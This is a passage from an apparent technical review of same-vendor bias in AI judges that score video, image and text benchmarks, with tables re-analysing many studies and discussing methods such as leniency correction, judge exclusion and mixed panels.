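Some of the differences have simpler explanations. People scored the look of Veo's videos 0.41 points above Sora's, while the judge gave both about 4.6. The judge missed a difference that people saw, which helped Sora. People also slightly preferred Veo's sound, but the judge rated Sora's much higher. This may be partly because Sora's clips had stereo sound and Veo's had mono.

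Comparing a single judge with human ratings is therefore not enough to establish a vendor bias of a few tenths of a point. At least one judge from an unrelated company has to score the same clips. If its scores exceed the human ratings by the same amount, the cause is probably the clips or a weakness the judges share.

### Telling real clips from generated ones

The most direct suggestion of vendor bias in pixel-generated video comes from a different kind of test, *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which asked vision-language models whether clips were real or generated. The clips were ASMR videos, which feature close-up actions and quiet sounds such as cutting, tapping and brushing. For each generator, the models received eight frames from each of about 100 generated clips and about 100 real clips, which were the same for every generator.

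Wang and colleagues describe a potential "intra-family bias" in which models seemed unusually poor at detecting clips from their own company's generator (Gemini with Veo, and GPT with Sora). They suggest that a company may use its vision-language model as a reward model or evaluator while training the generator. Training would then remove the faults that the model detects and leave those it misses. No evidence from Google's or OpenAI's training supports this hypothesis.

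The published accuracies make it possible to check the first pair. The table compares Veo 3.1 Fast with four generators from other sources: two versions of Wan2.2, Open-Sora 2 and HunyuanVideo. The real clips are the same in every column, so a model's tendency to answer "real" cancels out in the difference between columns. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Scorer | Accuracy on the four other generators | Accuracy on Veo | Difference, points |
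|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.9% | 52.5% | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 56.5% | 54.6% | −2.0 |
| GLM-4.5V (Zhipu) | 59.9% | 54.6% | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3% | 47.7% | −6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 51.6% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.6% | 77.9% | +8.3 |
| People | 90.0% | 81.3% | −8.8 |

The two Gemini 2.5 models fit the claim. The GPT models lost an average of 1.9 points in the switch to Veo, so the double difference is −4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −8.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro it is +10.3, strongly in the other direction. The average across the three Gemini models is about −1 point.

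Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in accuracy on Veo clips can be explained without a vendor tie. People also found Veo the hardest generator to detect, so its clips were probably the most realistic. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored close to chance on Veo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell further because it had been higher on the other generators. This is a floor effect, the counterpart of the ceiling effect in the study of weather edits.

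The result for Gemini 3 Pro needs some caution too. It appears among results for models that received sound, and sound helped Gemini 2.5 Pro reach 56.0% on Veo and Gemini 2.5 Flash reach 52.6%. Those scores narrow the gap between the generations, but it is still more than 20 points. The paper's other accuracy measure, the F1 score, can't be used to confirm the figure, because three of the four F1 scores listed for Gemini 3 Pro are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

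Anyone recalculating these numbers should also avoid the appendix's raw Veo counts. They show Gemini 2.5 Flash detecting 5 of 100 Veo clips, while the main results imply 16 of 99. The Veo counts for four models appear to be in the wrong tables, and using them would make Flash look far more biased.

The unadjusted figures contradict the claim that GPT models are especially likely to mistake Sora videos for real ones. GPT-5 was 95.4% accurate on Sora 2, the highest of any model on that generator, because of Sora's visible watermark, which several models treated as proof that a clip was generated. Without the watermark, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 53.4%. The three GPT models were then on average 2.1 points less accurate on Sora than on the four other generators, but the two Gemini 2.5 models were 3.7 points less accurate, so the GPT models still did not have a particular weakness on Sora.

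The reward-model hypothesis could still hold for particular model versions. If Google had trained Veo 3.1 with feedback from a Gemini 2.5 model, Veo's videos might fool Gemini 2.5 models but not Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro may simply be a better detector, and the data can't separate the two explanations. A stronger test would compare several Veo versions with the Gemini models that existed when Google trained each one.

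### Why being fooled is not the same as scoring higher

A model that mistakes a generated clip for real footage misjudges the clip's origin. A benchmark judge usually scores other properties, such as whether the clip matches the prompt. It can give full marks to a clip it confidently classifies as generated, or mark down one it classifies as real for missing the requested object.

Some scoring instructions explicitly separate video quality from realism. Liang and colleagues told their judge to ignore whether the content looked realistic when scoring video quality, and to give good animation high marks. If such a judge is wrong about a clip's origin, the mistake shouldn't raise the clip's score.

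Detecting generated video and scoring its physical plausibility overlap when both depend on the same faults. In one clip that Wang and colleagues generated with Sora, a tomato keeps its shape after a knife slices it. A judge that misses this may call the clip real and give it a high score for physical plausibility. If Gemini missed more faults in Veo's clips than in others, both its detection rate and its physics scores would be biased towards Veo. A study would need to collect both judgements on the same clips to find out how often the two errors occur together.

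Detection results can also help distinguish between possible causes of bias. A judge that recognised its own vendor's style should find those clips easier to identify as generated. Poor detection of Veo by Gemini would therefore count against recognition as the cause and fit better with training that had removed the faults Gemini can see. A visible watermark can strongly affect detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 96% of Sora's clips as generated with the watermark and 25% without it, but these results don't show whether the watermark would change a quality score.

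### Image generators

Image benchmarks offer more cases where the judge and the generator come from the same vendor, because Google and OpenAI both make widely used image generators and judges. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 1,241 tasks. Each task combines up to seven reference images with visual instructions, such as a box marking where a person should stand or an arrow showing the direction of the light. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every result on a 10-point scale, and the main results average the two judges' scores.

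Averaging the two judges' scores hides any disagreement between them. If each judge added half a point to images from its own vendor's generators, the average would rise by a quarter of a point for all four Google and OpenAI generators and stay the same for the other four, which include FLUX.1 Kontext and two versions of Qwen-Image-Edit. The Google and OpenAI generators did score higher overall, so such a bonus could account for part of their lead. Calculating a double difference would require each judge's separate scores, with the other four generators as the baseline.

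The same companies' models also helped to build the test. GPT-5 proposed the layouts and arrow directions, Gemini helped to check the tasks, and GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana made 359 of the 777 reference images. If a generator can more easily reproduce a subject that it originally drew, its results will in fact be better, and both judges will score them higher. Oshima and colleagues also used Qwen3-VL as a judge, which comes from neither Google nor OpenAI but shares a vendor with Qwen-Image-Edit.

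Images can stand in for video in some respects, because the same companies make both kinds of generator and the same models often judge them. A preference for a company's colours, lighting or composition could appear in a single frame, and image tests are an inexpensive way to look for one. In the study of weather edits, for example, a Gemini judge showed no clear preference for Google's images, although the samples were too small to rule out a slight one.

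Judges may be more closely related to image generators than to video generators. Many recent image generators are built on large multimodal language models, while Veo and Gemini are separate models. A judge's preference for its own vendor's images might come from that shared foundation and not appear in video.

Tests on still images could also miss bias that affects video scores, because a still image has no motion, timing or sound. In WorldJen, Gemini's surplus for Veo relative to Claude came mostly from qualities that involve movement or events. The surplus, calculated with the same double difference as before, was 0.25 points for the four qualities grouped under logic and physics, and 0.43 for physical mechanics alone. It averaged zero for the four aesthetic qualities, such as lighting and composition. These figures cover only 20 prompts and may reflect a real difference in how well the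 two judges see motion. If they reflect a preference for Veo, a test on still images would have missed it.

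## What a test of only some vendor pairs leaves unknown

VibeVideoBench's nine systems came from six companies, but its three visual judges came from only two, Google and OpenAI. That gives 27 combinations of judge and system, and six of them share a vendor:

| Vendor of the system | Systems | Cells | Cells with a judge from the same vendor | Cells where judge and system are the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
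| Google | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 6 | 3 |

Only three cells pair a judge with a different model from its own vendor: J1 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, J2 with Gemini 4 Argon and J3 with GPT-6 Astra. All the evidence on whether a judge favours its vendor, and not just itself, comes from these cells. The benchmark can't show how a Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM judge would treat its own vendor's videos. None of its cells contains a clip from a pixel generator.

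Some tests have fewer than three such cells. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared judges of written answers, using one model from each family. It found no self-preference, but its design couldn't have separated self-preference from other traits of the individual models.

### Many videos but only two vendors

Diao and colleagues calculated their relative scores from 1,886 videos. Using many videos makes the average in each cell more precise, but it doesn't add vendors to the test. They resampled the videos to get their 95% intervals, so the intervals show how much the results might change if the same judges scored other videos, but not how much they might change with other judges.

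On a scale from 1 to 5, the preference for the judge's own family averages about zero for Google's two judges and 0.16 points for OpenAI's judge, so the average for the two vendors is 0.08. If we treat the two vendors as a sample of all vendors, we have only two values, and the standard 95% interval for the average across all vendors extends 1.05 points on either side of 0.08. Scoring more videos would narrow the interval only if the two vendors' figures moved closer together.

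A count of cells can also make coverage look broader than it is. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tested how nine models interpret 12 short animations of moving triangles. Three judges scored every model on every clip, which gave 324 cells, and in 60 of them the judge and the tested model came from the same family. Those 60 cells cover only five judge-model pairings, each repeated for 12 clips. Leaving them out didn't change the median scores, and the paper calls the bias null at the level of the panel median. That wording is suitably narrow, because a median of three scores often stays the same when one of them is too high.

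*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows how much the number of judges matters. Its first analysis of ten judges assumed the same degree of self-preference in all of them, and a second let it vary by judge. The estimates stayed the same but became less certain, and average self-preference was not significant for any of the scored qualities.

The result of a partial test depends on which judges it includes. With only two of their eleven models, Sai Teja and colleagues would have found an average self-preference of at least 6.7 points if one was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and typically about 1.6 points otherwise. The direction of the bias can also vary. Of the 20 judges Yang and colleagues tested on pairs of equally good texts, eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

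### Two judges reveal only the sum of their biases

Suppose a test has one judge and one system from Google and one of each from OpenAI. Google's judge adds b(G) to its own vendor's score, OpenAI's judge adds b(O), and L is how much more lenient Google's judge is in general. The gap between the judges, Google's score minus OpenAI's, is then:

gap on Google's system = L + b(G)

gap on OpenAI's system = L − b(O)

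Subtracting the second gap from the first removes L and leaves the sum of the two judges' biases, b(G) + b(O). If the sum is 0.3, each judge may have a bias of 0.15, or one may have a bias of 0.3 and the other none. Google's judge could also have a bias of 0.5 while OpenAI's marks its own vendor down by 0.2.

If the judges differ in no other way, the gap between their scores on a neutral system is L. Comparing the other two gaps with L then gives each bias separately.

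The same problem affects pairwise comparisons, where leniency has no effect. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a method for correcting rankings made by AI judges, proves that judges from only the two candidates' families can't separate family bias from quality. In its example, each judge picks each candidate half the time. This could happen because the candidates are equally good and the judges are fair, or because one candidate is clearly better but both judges are biased towards the other by the same amount. A judge from a third family would tell the two cases apart, because it has no candidate of its own to favour.

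Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EduIllustrate*, provide real figures for the calculation. Their benchmark asks language models to explain school science and maths problems in text, with still diagrams drawn by code. The main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models tested. To check for self-preference, they had GPT-5 score the same explanations of 20 problems:

| Explanations by | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | GPT-5 minus Gemini |
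|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 61.2% | +20.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 79.6% | 88.8% | −9.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8% | 81.2% | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 74.6% | 67.8% | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 63.4% | +9.4 |

Bi and colleagues read the 9.2 and the 20.6 as the two judges' self-preference and conclude that Gemini's is less than half as large as GPT-5's. This reading assumes that the judges are equally lenient. The data alone fix only the sum, 29.8 points, and the split depends on which neutral model supplies the leniency estimate:

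| Neutral model used | GPT-5 judge's extra leniency | Gemini's self-preference | GPT-5's self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal leniency assumed) | 0 | 9.2 | 20.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −2.4 | 6.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | +7.0 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +9.4 | 18.6 | 11.2 |

GPT-5 is by far the more biased judge when Kimi is the anchor, but Gemini is the more biased judge when the anchor is Qwen or Claude. Bi and colleagues call Kimi a neutral anchor, citing the small gap between the two judges' scores for it, but that shows only that the judges agree about Kimi. Qwen and Claude are just as independent of GPT-5 and Gemini as Kimi is.

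The anchors disagree because the judges differ in how widely they spread their scores as well as in leniency. Gemini's scores for the three neutral models span 17.8 points and GPT-5's only 6.0, so GPT-5 looks generous to weaker models whoever made them. A straight line fitted to the three neutral models predicts that GPT-5 would give its own explanations 72.2%, 9.6 points less than it actually gave them. Gemini's bonus to itself, estimated from the same line, is about 5.3 points on its own scale. Three models are too few to rely on a fitted line. Both judges probably favour themselves, but we can't tell from these data which does so more.

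Gemini's leaderboard lead over Kimi depended on the judge. It was 7.6 points when Gemini judged and only 0.8 when GPT-5 did.

VibeVideoBench has five neutral systems, so it can separate the Google judges' bias from the OpenAI judge's, but its estimates also depend on which neutral systems are used as the baseline. J3's surplus for OpenAI's two systems is 0.10 points with GLM-5.3-Flash as the baseline and 0.23 with the Claude systems.

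### A reference judge from the same vendor

Two of VibeVideoBench's three panels are Google models, and the relative score compares each panel with the other two. Suppose J1 and J2 both add b points to every Google system and J3 adds nothing. The comparison then gives:

| Panel | Bonus for Google's systems | Average bonus from the other two panels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (Google) | b | b/2 | +b/2 |
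| J2 (Google) | b | b/2 | +b/2 |
| J3 (OpenAI) | 0 | b | −b |

Each Google judge shows only half of its bias, because the other Google judge raises the baseline. If all the reference judges came from Google, none of the bias would show. These figures apply before each panel's scores are centred on its overall average. Centring shifts the individual values but doesn't change the difference between Google's systems and the others.

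If J1 and J2 shared a bonus for Google's videos, J3, OpenAI's judge, would appear harsh on Google by the full amount of that bonus. With a shared bonus of 0.2 points, J3's relative scores should be 0.2 lower for Google's systems than for neutral systems, but they are about 0.06 higher. A shared bonus of 0.2 points is therefore possible only if J3 itself favors Google's videos by roughly a quarter of a point. That seems unlikely, but the check depends on a single outside judge, and J3's own preferences could more easily hide a smaller shared bonus.

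Judges from one vendor can also have opposite biases, which a vendor average hides. In VibeVideoBench, J1 places Google's systems low and J2 places them high, so the two biases nearly cancel out.

### Biases too small to detect

The interval for each judge's preference for its own family is about 0.06 points on either side, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03. A test normally counts a bias as detected when the interval excludes zero. The chance of this depends on the true bias:

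| True bias, points | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 17% |
| 0.06 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 84% |
| 0.12 | 98% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a bias that exists, and this kind of test reaches that only for biases of about 0.09 points or more. For a single cell, such as J3's scores for GPT-6 Astra, the interval is wider, so the threshold is nearer 0.11.

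Smaller biases can still matter on a leaderboard. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash are 0.008 points apart. If J2 added a bonus to the four visual marks of its own vendor's model, about a fifth of that bonus would remain after averaging over five marks and three panels and counting missing videos as zeros. A bonus of 0.04 would therefore be enough to explain the whole gap, and a test with this precision would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

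Because the uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of videos, detecting a bias of 0.03 points as reliably as the current test detects 0.09 would take about nine times as many videos, or roughly 17,000. The result would still apply only to the same three judges.

### How studies report finding no bias

Many benchmarks report that they found no vendor bias, and the wording ranges from cautious to absolute. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, use both styles. Their benchmark asks models what a picture or video implies, for example why someone stopped running after a bus. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then checked five models' written answers against fixed criteria. Subtracting each judge's leniency left four same-vendor differences:

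| Judge | Model judged | Remaining difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | −0.80 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | +1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | −0.44 |

The main text states that there is no self-preference, but the appendix reports only "no detectable evidence of it at the resolution HSS currently supports". The appendix's wording is the accurate one, because two judges typically disagreed on about 3% of some 520 answers per model, which makes the gap between their scores uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. A one-point bias could easily go unnoticed, and it would be larger than the gaps between some models on the full leaderboard. Claude Opus 5, which judged that leaderboard, scored 30.5%, between Qwen3.8-Flash with 30.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 30.0%.

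*The Single-File Test* (Cabezas Palacios, 2026) used material closer to code-made video. Four model families each wrote 17 small browser applications, and Gemini scored screen recordings of them without being told which model had made each one. The author also scored them, sometimes knowing which model had made them. Gemini's marks were on average 0.56 points out of 10 higher than the author's. The author agreed in all 11 experiments where Gemini placed its own family's application ahead overall. The clearest sign that Gemini might favor its own family was in the marks for following the prompt, but it wasn't statistically significant.

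Cabezas Palacios describes the question as unresolved, which is fair given only 17 comparisons. A bias would have to be at least 0.7 times as large, roughly, as the typical variation from one experiment to the next for a test of this size to detect it four times out of five. If that variation were one point on a 10-point scale, the test would usually miss a bonus of half a point.

*WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) states that it did not measure same-vendor bias. Five models each wrote a program for a three-dimensional island, and a judging system read the code and explored the running world. All the judging models came from Google, which also made one of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a judge from another vendor, there is no way to distinguish a bonus for Gemini from better work. Gemini came last, as the paper mentions, with 149.0 of 280 points, but the next model had 187.8, so Gemini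 would have stayed last even with a bonus of 38 points. The judging system does limit a judge's freedom by checking quoted code against the program and some visual claims against measured pixels.

Other studies did use an outside judge. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, replaced the same-vendor member of a three-judge panel with a DeepSeek model. It did this for four models, with 250 samples each. The share of behaviour rated safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and the paper reports no statistically detectable effect but allows for a slight one. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), which tests how well models understand South Asian memes, concludes without qualification that family overlap does not inflate scores, partly because a Qwen judge gave a Qwen model 3.27, while a Gemini judge gave it 3.38 and people gave it 3.80. But the Qwen judge was stricter in general, so it could still have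 favoured the Qwen model.

*DistressBench* (2026) used three judges to score 25 models on how well they support people in a crisis. After corrections for leniency and quality, the judges' differences for their own families were between −0.009 and +0.012. These are unremarkable, since the standard deviation of the differences was 0.016 and the largest one outside the judges' own families was 0.058. The paper concludes that there is no material self-preference because no own-family difference exceeds that maximum. As a general rule this would be too lenient, since a bias of 0.05 would pass although it is three times the standard deviation.

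The most informative wording states how large a bias the test could have missed. For example, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that a study by Guey and Bougault found no self-preference in four model families but could not exclude effects below 13 percentage points.

### A test with seven companies

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) covered far more vendors. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Judges from the same seven companies then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. This design can test whether models defend their own company when they answer, and whether judges give higher marks when the story is about their own company. In the table, a value of 1 would equal the full range of the scoring scale.

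| Company | Favouring its own company when answering | Favouring its own company when judging |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.003 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.007 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | −0.005 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.001 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | +0.016 |
| Meta | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.004 |

The first four companies' models clearly favoured their own company when answering. When judging, none of the seven companies' models did, and every 95% interval includes zero. Finke and Casper regard this as evidence that the bias is absent in judges, and seven companies make the case stronger than two would. But the intervals don't rule out some bias. DeepSeek's extends to 0.045, or 0.18 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which is about as large as the own-model surpluses in VibeVideoBench.

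However, the judge test pairs the judge's company with the company in the news story, whichever model wrote the answer, so it measures something different from same-vendor bias. A Claude judge that gave higher marks to answers written by Claude, regardless of the story, could pass this test. Finke and Casper attribute the null result to the judges not knowing which model had written each answer. That would be a reason to expect little bias towards the answer's author, but not towards the company in the story, which the judges' instructions named. The same data could be used to pair each judge with the model that wrote the answer, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

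If the study had included only Google and OpenAI, the two vendors of VibeVideoBench's visual judges, its results for answers would have shown a slight negative effect and a slight positive one. It would have missed xAI's effect, which is four times as large as OpenAI's.

### Other vendors, later versions and other scores

A result from Google's and OpenAI's judges gives little basis for conclusions about other vendors, because each company chooses its own training data and methods, and the possible causes of bias depend on those choices. The Claude judge in ReelCodeBench showed some signs of favouring Anthropic's models, a pairing that VibeVideoBench doesn't include.

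A result may not hold for the same vendor's next model. In the tests by Finke and Casper, DeepSeek V3.2 favoured its own company by 0.133 when answering, and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 0.048. For all four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model tested favoured its own company least. This could be a trend, but Finke and Casper also suggest that newer models may more often notice that they are being tested. Among video judges, VibeVideoBench found a surplus for GPT-5.6 Sol's own videos, whereas ReelCodeBench used the later GPT-6.1 Sol and found no sign of self-preference. The tasks and baselines also differed, so the change of version may not explain the different results.

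A finding for one kind of score also doesn't settle the others. The relative scores from Diao and colleagues cover four visual marks but not the sound or the nearly 13,000 pass/fail checks. The published averages allow a rough calculation for both. For sound, J2's surplus for its own model is about zero, compared with 0.16 for the visual marks. For the pass/fail checks it is 5.0 percentage points, but J2 also has a surplus of 3.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another vendor. J2 passes almost 96% of all checks, so a ceiling effect is the more likely explanation for both surpluses.

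The sound scores involve another company tie that the coverage table doesn't include. The agents' only speech tool was Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS-Flash, and J3's sound judge is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. J3 scored sound 0.61 points higher than the other two panels did. The judge may be lenient in general, or it may favour the voice of its own vendor's tool. All nine agents had the same tool, so either explanation would produce higher scores for all of them. To separate the two, researchers could replace the narration in some videos with another company's synthetic voice and have all three panels score them again.

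## Choosing and combining judges to limit the effect

Benchmark builders can limit same-vendor bias without knowing its exact size. They can change which judges score which systems, combine several judges, or estimate each judge's preference and subtract it. Each method sacrifices data or accuracy, and some also require human ratings.

### Hiding the names

The easiest precaution is to hide which system made each video, and benchmarks usually do this already. Evidence from text suggests that this does little to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four vendors answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, shuffled and unnamed. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight judges favoured their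 own.

Showing the names on 200 of the questions reduced this self-preference slightly, by about 0.09 positions. The preference also persisted with and without a scoring rubric. Hiding names is still worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but it isn't evidence that a benchmark's judges are neutral.

### Excluding judges from the same vendor

A stricter rule drops every score that a judge gives to its own vendor's systems. A system can then gain or lose simply because the excluded judge was harsh or lenient, as in CompanionBench and VibeVideoBench.

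Suppose three judges have no vendor bias at all. Google's judge is 0.4 points stricter than OpenAI's, and Alibaba's is 0.4 points more lenient. They score four generators, including Kling, whose vendor made none of the judges:

| Judge | Veo | Sora | Wan | Kling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Alibaba | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average of all three | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
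| Average without the vendor's own judge | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

All three judges together rank the models in the order Sora, Veo, Wan, Kling. Dropping own-vendor scores removes Veo's strictest judge, which wrongly moves Veo above Sora, and Wan's most lenient judge, which wrongly moves Wan below Kling.

Estimating each judge's leniency before dropping any scores fixes this. All three judges scored Kling and none is tied to it, so their scores of 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 give leniencies of −0.4, 0 and +0.4. Subtracting these from the remaining scores restores the original averages. A real benchmark needs several neutral systems, preferably close in quality to the systems being compared. If the estimate for Google's judge were off by 0.2 points, Sora's corrected average would be off by 0.1, which could erase its lead.

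Another way to avoid the distortion is to compare two systems using only judges with no tie to either. In the example, only Alibaba's judge could then compare Veo with Sora, and no judge could compare Veo, Sora and Wan together. Yang and colleagues avoided the conflict by excluding their two judges' model families from the 20 models they evaluated. A video benchmark that did this with a Gemini judge would have to leave out Veo, which many readers would want to see ranked.

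### Measuring a judge's preference against human votes

Excluding judges from scoring their own vendor's systems removes an especially large share of judgments in pairwise comparisons, because a judge is excluded from any pair that includes even one of those systems. If a vendor has three of the nine systems, its judge can't score 21 of the 36 possible pairs.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) is a preregistered study of text that used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Five judges from three vendors judged the same pairs in both orders. Excluding each judge's own vendor would have removed 31% to 63% of the comparisons, so Han and Kim kept them all and measured the judges' preferences against the users' votes.

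The table shows how much higher each judge scored a vendor's systems than the voters did, on a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The last column is the figure for the judge's own vendor minus the average for the other four vendors, which include Mistral and Alibaba.

| Judge | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems | Own vendor minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | +0.173 |
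| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | +0.129 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.039 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | +0.193 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own vendors, while Haiku marked its own vendor down. Luna's interval, from −0.082 to 0.003, includes zero. A rule that treats all Anthropic judges alike would overlook the opposite biases of Haiku and Opus.

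Luna, an OpenAI model, showed the largest preference in the table, which was for Anthropic's systems. Excluding own-vendor scores would not have removed it. A vendor tie also explains less of Flash-Lite's result than the last column suggests. Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 0.155 higher than the voters did, but Haiku, which has no tie to Google, scored them 0.126 higher. Most of Flash-Lite's 0.155 gap may come from AI judges and voters valuing different things.

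Builders can subtract preferences measured this way from the scores, but doing so makes human votes the standard. An arena vote records which answer one user liked, and that answer may not be the more accurate one. The method also requires human ratings of the same outputs. Han and Kim had a public set of votes, and running the judges cost only about $157, but a video benchmark would usually have to collect the ratings itself, as it would for the human-anchored residuals described earlier.

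Han and Kim departed from their registered plan by dropping a sixth judge, an open-weight model from another organisation, after seeing the Anthropic judges' results. They give a logistical reason, but the change left the study with judges from only three vendors, all of which also made some of the evaluated systems.

### Replacing the overlapping judge

A benchmark with a panel can replace only the judge that shares a vendor with the system being scored, as the agent-safety test *AURA-Eval* did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its panel normally decides whether an action is safe by majority vote among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The swap changed the results for the four models as follows:

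| Model scored | Rated safe by the original panel | Rated safe after the swap | Difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 76.4% | +0.4 | −1.0 to 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.4% | +2.0 | −1.1 to 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 79.6% | +0.4 | −0.9 to 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 69.6% | +0.8 | −1.3 to 2.9 |

All four intervals include zero, and the largest shift is small compared with the 12.9-point gap between the benchmark's closest frontier and open-weight models. The shift therefore doesn't change the benchmark's main conclusion about those two groups. However, the judges scored written agent actions, so the figures don't show how large the shift would be for video.

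Results from a three-judge panel reveal little about the individual judges, because majority voting hides much of each judge's preference. One judge's vote matters only when the other two disagree. If the other two disagree on 20% of samples, and the judge that shares a vendor with the video generator wrongly passes an extra 10% of those, the panel's pass rate rises by only 2 points.

All four differences are positive, which could reflect a slight same-vendor bias or a stricter replacement judge. To distinguish between these explanations, the builders could make the same swaps for models with no tie to any judge. If DeepSeek is stricter, those models' scores should fall too.

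A replacement judge may also have a less obvious tie to the model it scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, checks whether each judge shares a family with the evaluated model or with the model that produced its training data. The same check would flag Alibaba's Qwen as a judge for Seedance, whose prompt rewriter started as an Alibaba model.

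### Averaging a mixed panel

Averaging dilutes a bias that only some of the judges have. If m of k judges each add b points to one vendor's systems, the panel's average for those systems rises by:

shift = (m/k) × b

If each Google judge gives Veo's videos a bonus of 0.3 points, one Google judge on a panel of three raises Veo's average score by 0.1, and two raise it by 0.2. Adding neutral judges reduces the shift, to 0.06 for one Google judge in five, but every added judge has to score every video.

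Some evidence from text evaluation supports mixing vendors. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, removing one family from a balanced panel of four changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. The Qwen judge alone differed from the balanced panel in 22.1% of comparisons, and the Gemma judge alone in 58.3%, although much of Gemma's difference came from its tendency to pick whichever answer came first.

Averaging judges' scores doesn't reduce an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each overrate smooth, slow camera movement by 0.2 points, and one vendor's generator uses it in every clip. The panel's average score for that generator will be 0.2 points too high, and adding more judges with the same bias won't change that.

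Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap in a text task with 100 human labels for each item. The calculation converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The errors of nine judges from seven families had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. At the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

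The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Han and Kim likewise found that the majority vote of their five judges matched the voters' ranking of the systems less closely than the two best single judges did.

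Panels are still useful because identifying the best judge takes human labels, and a builder without them may pick a poor one. Han and Kim compared judges' verdicts with human votes on 23 pairs of systems for which the votes gave a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each named the winner people chose in 22 pairs and made the same mistake in the other, so requiring them to agree gained nothing. Luna reached a clear verdict in 14 pairs and was right in only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of the wrong verdicts, but it left a verdict for only eight of the 23 pairs.

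### Weighting the panel with human ratings

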